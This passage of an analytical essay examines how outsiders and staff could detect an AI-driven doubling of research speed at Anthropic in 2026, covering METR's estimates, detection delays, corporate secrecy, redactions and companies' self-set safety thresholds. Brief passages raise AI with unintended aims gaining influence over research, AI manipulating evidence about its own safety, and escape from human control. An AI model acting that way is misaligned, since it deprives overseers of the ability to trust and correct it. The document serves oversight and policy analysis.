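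So people with internal data could detect a doubling, but even with about a year of it to study, they disagreed about its size. The company's staff had reached a similar position by August. Brinsa writes that Anthropic then told the public that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, but in a private report gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report.

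### Personal speed and company progress

Anthropic's staff informally reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, yet METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Both figures could be right because they measure different things.

It isn't always clear what people mean when they give such a number. Redwood Research suggests testing a claimed fourfold speed-up by asking whether Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but could fit four hours of work into every hour. This test is demanding because the extra time would apply to everything, including meetings, reading and thinking. Someone who answers a survey may instead be thinking of the tasks on which AI helps most.

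Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week on code and AI makes that part 12 times as fast. Work that took 100 hours now takes about 63, made up of 60 hours of other work and about 3 of coding, so the researcher is about 1.6 times as fast overall. The company gains less than that if the resulting experiments have to wait for chips. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that making labour 1.6 times as productive would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

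But the reported twelvefold speed-up may not be an exaggeration, since it is close to the tenfold increase that Cotra estimated would be needed to double progress. Neither number is precise, but their similarity gives some support to both.

There are reasons to doubt the earlier surveys. Todd reports that in February 2026 researchers put their productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.6 at 2 times, shortly before the March poll that gave 4 times for Mythos Preview. In a separate survey of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Todd thinks the heaviest users of AI are overrepresented, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the real gain from Mythos Preview at about 1.6 times. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report criticised the company's survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. An earlier METR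 study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

Counting lines of code doesn't rely on people's opinions, but Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in lines per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) drew a lower estimate of the gain from the same figure, but that estimate depends on the new lines being as good and as concise as the old ones, and others at METR disagree with it.

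Surveys may still help if a company asks the same people the same question every month. A person who always overestimates the benefit by 50% will still report a rise when the benefit doubles. The company would learn little about how fast its research was going, but it might learn that something had changed.

### Deciding that AI is the cause

Claude Mythos Preview showed how difficult it is to explain a rise that everyone can see. On Anthropic's index, it appeared to pack about six months of progress into two. Todd considered four explanations:

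- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after falling behind.
- Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't keep doing.
- Models had learned general skills that help with many long tasks at once.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing about three times as fast.

Only the last of these would mean that AI was speeding up AI research. Todd found the first two most plausible but could not rule out any of them. METR's later finding about training compute is evidence against the second explaining the whole acceleration, but METR had many more months of data than Todd, as well as access to the company's records.

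A controlled experiment would be a more direct test. A company could forbid AI on randomly chosen tasks and compare how long they take with how long tasks take when AI is allowed. When METR (2026) used this method to study software developers, some avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish quickly, because they dreaded having to do them by hand. If the tasks on which AI helps most are left out, the experiment will understate AI's effect. Running the test would also slow down part of an AI company's research.

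The cause of an acceleration can also change. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of it now. So staff could have correctly concluded in December that AI wasn't responsible, and that conclusion could have become false by the following autumn without any visible break in the index.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone knew how much AI the company used. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about AI research automation, describes some observers who take the present use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. An engineer with the second view might watch AI agents take over one task after another and not think it worth reporting.

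### How long a doubling can go unnoticed

A hypothetical example shows why even a large change takes so long to detect. Suppose a company's capability index has risen 10 points a year, with individual models typically landing about 2 points above or below the trend line. Then the pace doubles to 20 points a year.

Two months after the doubling, a new model will be about 1.7 points above the old trend. This is less than the usual scatter, and about one model in five would land that high by luck. After six months the excess is 5 points, two and a half times the scatter, which would happen by luck less than once in a hundred models. Staff can then be fairly confident that the pace has changed, but the index has already risen 10 points, an increase that used to take a year.

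A bigger acceleration shows up sooner. If f is the new pace divided by the old, the excess grows by 10(f − 1) points a year, so it reaches 5 points after 1/(2(f − 1)) years:

| New pace | Time until the excess is 5 points | Total rise by then | Time for that rise at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 15 points | 18 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 10 points | 12 months |
| 4 times | 2 months | 6.7 points | 8 months |
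| 10 times | 20 days | 5.6 points | Almost 7 months |

However fast the new pace is, the index must rise more than 5 points before the excess reaches 5. In this example, the staff therefore learn of the change only after the index has risen at least as much as it used to in half a year. The table is also optimistic, because it assumes that they know the old trend exactly and have a new model to test at the right moment.

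Something similar happened with an earlier acceleration across the industry. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, but this finding used data up to November 2025. Analysts might have found the change earlier if they had looked. At the time, though, many people thought progress was slowing, and Todd remarks that the faster trend began just when people were saying that pre-training had hit a wall.

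Epoch AI tested for such changes in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* by fitting eight kinds of curve to the results up to some date and checking how well each predicted later ones. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models rose roughly two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which made any change hard to detect.

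### What would shorten the delay

Staff would notice sooner if they tested more often. In the example, staff who judge by a single model need to wait six months. If they tested a new model every month and considered all the results together, they would be equally confident after about five months. With weekly tests, they would need about three months. These figures assume that each result is independent evidence. Weekly snapshots of one model in training share its peculiarities, so the real gain would be smaller.

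Better tests would also shorten the wait. If the scatter were 1 point instead of 2, an excess of 2.5 points would be as convincing as 5 points was before, and the wait would fall from six months to three. A broader set of tasks could reduce the scatter. It could also include work without clear answers, which present measures mostly leave out. Epoch AI found acceleration in programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their training. A company that tested only these subjects might see a speed-up that didn't extend to other work, such as choosing research directions, or might miss a speed-up in that work.

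Staff could also act on weaker evidence. If they investigated whenever a model landed 2 points above the trend, they would usually start investigating two or three months after the pace doubled. They would also get false alarms, because about one model in six would land that high with no change in pace. This makes the rule a poor basis for shutting down research but a reasonable one for checking the compute records and interviewing the research teams.

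It would also help if staff wrote down their expectations in advance. Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A written forecast makes it harder to decide afterwards that the result was normal. Without one, people who expect little change may keep dismissing high scores as flukes.

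Someone also has to be responsible for collecting the evidence. Personnel staff know the headcount, finance staff know the spending, and the people who schedule the chips know which jobs are running. Anthropic already publishes some figures of this kind together. Simultaneous rises in AI-led research, unreviewed agent activity and compute for agents would be easier to interpret than a rise in only one of them.

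### Sudden jumps and gradual rises

A sudden jump is easier to see than a gradual rise. If a model in the invented example were 10 points above the trend, the gap would be five times the usual scatter, and staff could notice it without statistics. But they would have only one model from which to work out the cause, as with Mythos Preview. They also couldn't tell from a single jump whether the pace had changed or the company had made one large advance.

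A gradual rise takes longer to detect. If the pace in the example increased by 10% every month instead of doubling at once, the index would take about nine and a half months to get 5 points above the old trend. By then the pace would be about two and a half times its original level.

The acceleration would be even easier to miss if staff kept updating their idea of normal. If they compared the current pace with the average over the previous six months, it would always look about 1.3 times as fast, even after it had grown tenfold. METR avoided this mistake by comparing recent growth with a fixed earlier period.

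Staff might find it hardest to notice a sudden increase in pace after AI takes over the last task that had been limiting progress. Earlier test results would give little warning, and the time between tests would matter more than the scatter in the results. If the pace in the example rose tenfold just after a test and the next test came two months later, the index would by then have risen by almost 17 points, an increase that used to take 20 months. Researchers might notice sooner if agents began finishing in a day what the team had planned for a fortnight, provided enough people were still following the agents' work.

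## Whether a company could keep it secret

A company whose staff have noticed an acceleration can still decide not to tell anyone outside. It would be hiding how fast its models are improving and how little of the research still needs people. It couldn't hide that it uses AI in its research, since the leading developers all advertise this.

### Models the public never sees

Companies often deploy new models internally for AI research before releasing them, according to Toner and colleagues, so a model can help build the next one while outsiders are still testing the previous one. Anthropic's chart of the code its engineers produce marks the date staff got Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release date. Outside trackers usually have only the release date. Epoch AI's index, for example, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro under 18 November 2025, the day Google released it.

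If the delay between internal use and release stays the same, outsiders see the true pace a few months late. A growing delay is worse. Suppose a company used to produce a new model every four months and released each one a month after staff got it. Then its pace doubles, so that staff get an equally large improvement every two months, but the company holds each model back two months longer than the last:

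| Model | Staff get it | Public gets it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Month 1 | 1 month |
| B | Month 2 | Month 5 | 3 months |
| C | Month 4 | Month 9 | 5 months |
| D | Month 6 | Month 13 | 7 months |

The public still gets a new model every four months and sees no acceleration. When model D comes out in month 13, staff already have model G, which is three generations ahead.

AI companies don't release every model they train. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used both models heavily for coding and agentic work, and that Model 2 brought a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks. Anthropic told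 Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. An unreleased model is therefore not evidence that a company is hiding runaway self-improvement. But someone who judged Anthropic's progress only by its releases would have missed a more capable model that its staff already used heavily.

The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praises the company for disclosing alarming things when it didn't have to. He finds the 186-page report moderately reassuring, presuming that Anthropic hasn't silently left out the worst, but readers of the public version can't check whether it has.

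The public also gets the information late. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, but it covers only the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SiliconANGLE reports that a new edition appears every three to six months. If staff had started using a stronger model on 16 July, the public might have had to wait seven months, until the following February, to read about it in a risk report.

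How much could happen in seven months depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, a seven-month gap that starts with the first doubling contains one full doubling. If the gap starts with the fourth doubling, which takes 2.1 months, it contains more than nine, and the software would become over 500 times as efficient as it was at the start of the gap if no other limit intervened. Some limit probably would intervene, but a reporting schedule that suits the present pace could still miss most of a fast acceleration.

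The August report also revealed a safety lapse that outsiders had little chance of seeing. Anthropic has filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The August report came out four months after the lapse ended.

According to Mowshowitz, including Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimate of the company's recent pace of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier pace. The change is small and well within the uncertainty of METR's estimate. The unreleased models matter more as evidence that rapid progress continued after the jump at Mythos Preview.

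Even access to the same model doesn't show outsiders what a company can do with it. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do.

### Why companies might keep their best models inside

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues that the most advanced systems will exist first, and perhaps only, inside companies, because a company can use them to automate the work of skilled researchers, its scarcest resource. Faster research helps the company win a race in which the leader may take most of the gains, and keeping the work internal shields it from rivals and outside oversight. Apollo Research worries in particular that an AI with aims its developers did not intend could gain influence over the research, or that a few people could gain great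 power without anyone noticing.

This argument is about incentives, and a company with a motive for secrecy may have stronger motives for openness. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 AI researchers what they expected. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, and most of the others were academics.

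The study gives two figures for how many researchers expected secrecy. According to its abstract, 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves. The results section counts only the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release such models. Ten of them expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, four expected public release and six gave mixed answers. Even if all six mixed answers counted as predictions of secrecy, the total would be 16. The two counts may reflect different questions, since someone can expect companies to hold back more over time without expecting them to release nothing. It is safer to say that 10 of the 20 expected secrecy, or 40% of everyone interviewed.

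Neither figure is much evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, ten of whom they had found through personal contacts and recommendations. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories for the charts. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

The researchers were asked about AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. Companies have since let outsiders use models that meet this description, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which post-trained a smaller model by itself and which Epoch AI could test. Companies may still withhold their strongest models.

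The reasons the researchers gave are more useful than the totals:

| Reason | Favours | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model would help competitors | Secrecy | 12 |
| Compute is limited, and research may be the best use of it | Secrecy | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse the model | Secrecy | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and investment | Release | 10 |
| Governments would step in | Release | 7 |
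| Some companies' business models or cultures favour openness | Release | 6 |
| Outside customers know uses that the company doesn't | Release | 4 |
| Secrets get out anyway | Release | 3 |

The arguments about compute and revenue conflict the most. One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might produce research that would cost $1,000,000 in salaries. If every chip were that productive, a company would have little reason to sell AI. Since companies do sell it, the tenfold advantage probably applies only to the first automated researchers. Later ones would have to wait for chips to run their experiments, and at some point an extra chip would be worth more if it served customers.

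A startup founder in the study thought people overrate the chances of secrecy, because companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and investors want to see revenue growth. On this view, a model used only inside the laboratory is an expense that a competitor might not have. But a doctoral student described how a company could profit from its best model without releasing it, by using it to train cheaper models and selling only those. Investors would still see sales grow, and the public would still see regular launches. The need for revenue is therefore a good reason to expect companies to release some models, but a weaker reason to expect them to release their best.

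### Fewer researchers, fewer witnesses

Automation could also make a secret easier to keep by reducing the number of people who know it. One professor in the study by Field and colleagues expected companies to need fewer researchers once AI was improving itself.

The effect can be large. Suppose everyone who knows the secret has the same chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does so is then:

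| People who know | If each has a 1% chance of talking | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |

If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it within a year, a secret shared by 500 people will almost certainly get out in that time, while one shared by ten probably won't. But people influence one another, so a leak could be more or less likely than this. One person's decision to speak might encourage others, or a small group might share an outlook that makes all of them likely to stay silent.

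A secret is also easier to keep for a shorter time. The 500 people would have about a 28% chance of keeping it for three months, compared with 0.7% for a year. If AI shortened the time a company needed to make a large advance, its staff would have fewer chances to reveal the work before it was finished.

So far, though, the acceleration hasn't eliminated the employees who could reveal it. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the faster pace, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. As long as extra people speed up the work, a company that cuts staff to protect a secret also loses some of the speed that makes the secret valuable.

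Three of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted that a company could keep its advantage. Employees change jobs, spies steal information and other laboratories discover the same things. Leaks have already revealed some details of Anthropic's unreleased work. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's results, cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier called Capybara, larger and more capable than the company's Opus models. But outsiders can't tell how much AI contributed to building a model just from knowing that it exists and is large. A leak about the research process would have to come from someone who understood it, and a public used to bold claims about AI would have to believe the leak.

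### Keeping it from colleagues

A small group that wanted to keep self-improving AI secret within the company would have to hide it from colleagues who know far more than the public does and who share the same pool of chips. If 10% of the research compute went to a secret project, the other teams' experiments would take about 11% longer. Researchers who have to argue for every experiment would have reason to ask where the missing chips had gone, although they might accept rising demand as the explanation.

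Restricted access to a model wouldn't look strange in itself, because companies have ordinary reasons for it, such as testing and security. METR dated Anthropic's unreleased models by the day they became available to most employees, which implies that some employees may have had them earlier. The warning sign would be a project whose compute use nobody outside it could explain.

Whether a group could keep the work secret depends largely on whether it includes the company's leaders. If it doesn't, the leaders can demand an explanation of every large computing job, and the people who schedule the chips can check it. If the leaders are involved, colleagues who ask questions may get no answer and can appeal only to the board. This kind of secrecy would become easier if AI took over running and tracking the experiments.

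### What chips, power and money reveal

The physical side of AI is much harder to hide. If a company runs 100,000 chips and each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the total is 140 megawatts, roughly what more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Such a site needs a large building, a supply of chips and a grid connection, so builders, suppliers and utilities know about it, and satellites can photograph it.

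These signs let outsiders estimate what a company could do. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts the training of Mythos Preview at around 10^27 operations, a guess based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 290 days, so a company that wanted to finish in three months would need over 300,000 chips. Nobody could assemble that many without suppliers noticing.

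But the same analysis found no reliable compute figures for recent models, so it couldn't settle whether an unusually large training run explained the model's jump in ability. Outsiders could count the company's buildings and chips, but only its records showed what it had used them for. METR, which saw internal records, later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the wider acceleration.

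Revenue is another public sign. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd attributes much of this acceleration to combining two companies with different growth rates. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total increases, even if neither company speeds up.

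Revenue is also a poor way to detect a shift of chips from customers to research. Suppose revenue depends on the number of chips serving customers and is growing tenfold a year. Moving 5% of those chips to research would put revenue about eight days behind where it would have been, and moving 20% would put it five weeks behind. Analysts would struggle to tell either delay from an ordinary fluctuation in demand, although customers might complain about slower service.

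Companies that sell shares to the public must also disclose material facts, meaning those that would matter to a reasonable investor. An AI that could do most of a company's research would probably matter a great deal. It is less clear how much technical detail the company would have to give, because investors can judge its finances without knowing exactly how its research works.

A company that wants to impress investors so it can sell shares is also unlikely to stay silent about a large advance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* notes that Anthropic published its figures on AI's contribution days after filing to go public, and that nobody had audited them.

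A company can't easily hide how much compute it has, but it can hide how it divides that compute between customers, training and automated research, and what the research achieves. To reveal nothing, it would also have to resist commercial pressure to release and advertise its best work. Partial secrecy would be easier. For example, the company could release good models while hiding a better one and how fast that model was improving.

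Outsiders could notice if a company kept buying chips but stopped releasing better models, which might mean it was putting its compute into internal research. Two of the researchers in the study by Field and colleagues said that a decision to keep models internal to speed up research would be an important milestone. But a failed training run or a delay for safety testing could produce the same pattern, so outsiders would need to ask the company what had happened and have some way to check its answer.

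### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's assessment of Anthropic tests how much the public learns when a company cooperates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that METR received more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. The data included measurements from pre-training and post-training, as well as forecasts for a future model.

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version, but METR kept the right to say so and to tell readers whether important findings depended on it. METR included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR explains that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

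Readers would need these figures to judge whether the process could run away. Nobody outside Anthropic can work out its r without an estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning gains in software efficiency. The details of bottlenecks would help show whether more AI labour would keep speeding up research or just leave more agents waiting for chips. Mowshowitz lists the absence of any observed bottleneck or strong diminishing returns among the report's central conclusions, but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. If the forecasts were public, outsiders could compare them with the next models and see whether progress had surprised the company.

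METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". People who followed the story only in the news got even less information. In *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Scripps News says that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy on scaling up its models, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and repeated the company's stated reason for withholding them, which was that they could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded that reason without endorsing it.

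Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If it has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing it could help competitors do the same and leave everyone less time to prepare. But evidence of how AI speeds up research often also shows how to speed it up. The better the process works, the more reason a company has to withhold the evidence, so the public would probably see the least when it most needed to know. Redactions also serve the company's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to a particular one.

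Anthropic doesn't redact everything it can. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during publication. However, they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and saw less confidential data than the team that studied the acceleration, so Anthropic probably had less to remove.

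More limited evaluations depend heavily on what the company supplies. When METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Those tests could expose an obvious error about Claude Mythos 5.1, but they could not reveal a different model that nobody had mentioned.

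In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training data, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see such information and publish reasoned conclusions. This makes it harder to keep a secret from the evaluators, but the public still has to trust them. METR also acknowledges that it may get less access next time if it criticises a company's redactions.

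Writing in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that trusted evaluators aren't enough and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. An evaluator with full access can confirm that research has become twice as fast, but still has to decide what speed is too fast.

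## Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Developers try to decide in advance how fast is too fast by setting thresholds, which are levels of capability or research speed at which they have said they will report, add safeguards or stop. Thresholds are useful because self-improvement can build up gradually. If the pace of research rises by 5% a month, it doubles in a little over 14 months, but no single month looks very different from the one before. A manager who waits for an obvious moment to act may never find one. A threshold lets a company choose when to act before it knows what it would have to give up by doing so.

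### What each company measures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Its threshold for automated research covers fields in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself. For now Anthropic looks only at AI research, which is easier to assess and probably suits its models best. The threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (the substitution test), or if progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI (the acceleration test).

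OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. Critical means fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

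Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also separates acceleration from automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

| Threshold | What the company measures | Baseline | Who decides | What must follow |
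|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Whether models could replace all its researchers and engineers | The cost of those staff, within a factor of five | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Security research, logging of AI development, tests of models' aims, externally reviewed risk reports |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Pace of progress in overall capabilities | Twice the pace without significant help from AI | The same two people | The same measures |
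| OpenAI, High | How much a model helps each researcher | Researchers' work in 2024 | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Security controls, and safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Full automation, or a new generation in a fifth of the time | Progress in 2024 | The same leaders | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | Historical rates | An internal governance body | Tighter security, and a written safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
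| Google DeepMind, automation | Whether AI could do a whole team's work | The cost of that team | The same body | The same measures, with stricter security |

At all three companies, insiders decide whether the company has crossed its threshold. The required responses differ more, and only OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt. That threshold is also the furthest from being reached.

### How early the warning comes

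The simple model of self-improvement used earlier shows roughly how much less time a later threshold leaves. If r is 2 and software efficiency first doubles in six months, growth would become infinite after about 20 months unless something limited it. The pace reaches twice its starting level after about ten months, leaving ten, and five times its starting level after about 16 months, leaving four. For any r above 1, the time left in this model is the total time divided by the speed-up, so a threshold set at a twofold speed-up always leaves half the total time, and one set at fivefold leaves a fifth.

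OpenAI's speed indicator must also hold for several months before it counts, which could use up most of the four months. The company would then have to rely on recognising a superhuman research scientist sooner. A twofold threshold is safer, but it doesn't leave much time either, because staff may need several months to confirm a doubling.

The model covers only software, whereas Anthropic's test also counts gains from compute. If r is below 1, there is also no runaway to warn of. The comparison still supports a threshold that triggers early, because a false alarm leads to some extra work, while a late alarm may leave no time to do any.

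### Anthropic's acceleration test

To meet the acceleration test, Anthropic has to conclude three things:

1. It observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at double the baseline rate.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of this doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

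Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as achieving in one year what would take two years at the baseline rate. Its example is a company that normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its software each year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, which a company progressing at double the rate would achieve in one. If compute still only tripled, software would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, instead of three times. This is why Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling progress.

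Progress has to be twice as fast as each of two baselines. The first is the fastest progress that Anthropic sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed significantly. The second is the progress it would expect now without significant help from AI. Suppose a company's index never rose more than 10 points a year before AI contributed significantly, but with its present chips and staff the company would expect 13 points a year without that help. Its threshold is then 26 points a year, twice the higher baseline.

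Whether Anthropic had reached the threshold depends on the baseline. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled compared with its own past. METR's guess about AI's share of the increase implies that the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, which makes the actual pace only about 1.7 times the pace without AI. By this rough calculation, Anthropic had reached the threshold on the historical baseline but not on the no-AI baseline. Cotra, whose summary of the test mentions only the fastest earlier rate, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

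The second condition is met if Anthropic finds it plausible that AI is responsible. This low standard of proof suits a question on which even METR had to guess. The third condition excludes a speed-up that leads to no further acceleration.

Anthropic wants this test to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but admits that this has been hard to define in a usable way. It first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, with one level for automating entry-level research and another for dramatic acceleration. After rewriting the whole policy in February 2026, it revised the test in April and again in July. The July revision addressed the case where progress stays steady but would have slowed without AI. Suppose ideas became so hard to find that a company's pace would have halved, but AI made up the difference. AI would be doubling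 the rate of progress, but Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the two effects might go on cancelling each other out.

The substitution and acceleration tests would also both miss a company whose AI did 95% of the research and whose models improved 1.8 times as fast as before. Its staff might already struggle to follow the work, but neither test measures how well people understand it.

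### What crossing the line requires

Anthropic plans mostly protective work for this threshold. The company says it will pursue ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It will also test its models' behaviour systematically and try to become better at finding ways past its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so.

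According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October 2026 the company finished an automated system for attacking its own biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic compared the system's findings with those of the outsiders who had tested the filters between April and September.

The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. A developer past this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither an attacker backed by a leading state nor an insider with the highest access could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Its controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Since AI may by then produce much of the evidence about its own safety, the developer should also consider whether AI has manipulated that evidence. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these standards on its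 own.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now says it would strongly consider a pause, and its firmer promises to delay depend on what rivals do. Crossing the threshold therefore starts a programme of work and closer reporting, but doesn't by itself stop any research.

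The threshold measures speed but does not limit it. Anthropic may be moving towards a limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development. Anthropic reasons that rules against deploying dangerous models may need to be matched by rules on how quickly research proceeds.

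### From "very low" risk to a crossed threshold

Anthropic's assessment of where it stood relative to its thresholds changed considerably during 2026. In its February risk report, the company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted this conclusion but not the argument for it. It criticised flaws in the staff survey and the lack of any discussion of partial automation, and it found that Anthropic had counted one unanswered question as a "no".

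METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion in Anthropic's risk report if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of what people had learned since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in any important field, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. METR also reviewed the changes that Anthropic planned to make to the report, but still considered the argument inadequate (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

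Public experience could fill the gap in February because the public could use the model. The public has no experience with a model that only staff use, such as the unreleased Model 2 in the August report, so the company's argument may be the only one available, even if it is weak.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026). In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but estimated it at less than twofold.

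The private version was closer to the threshold, with a central estimate just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* adds that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR's calculation of 1.97 used one leading indicator from that version.

The public statement was consistent with that calculation, since 1.97 is less than two, but readers told only that the figure was below two might imagine 1.3 or 1.5 and conclude that the threshold was not close. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR also thought that the July models might already have crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

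Anthropic's next statements came in the documents for its share sale, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared version by version:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had missed an acceleration in this way before, and it might "imminently meet" the threshold |
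| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

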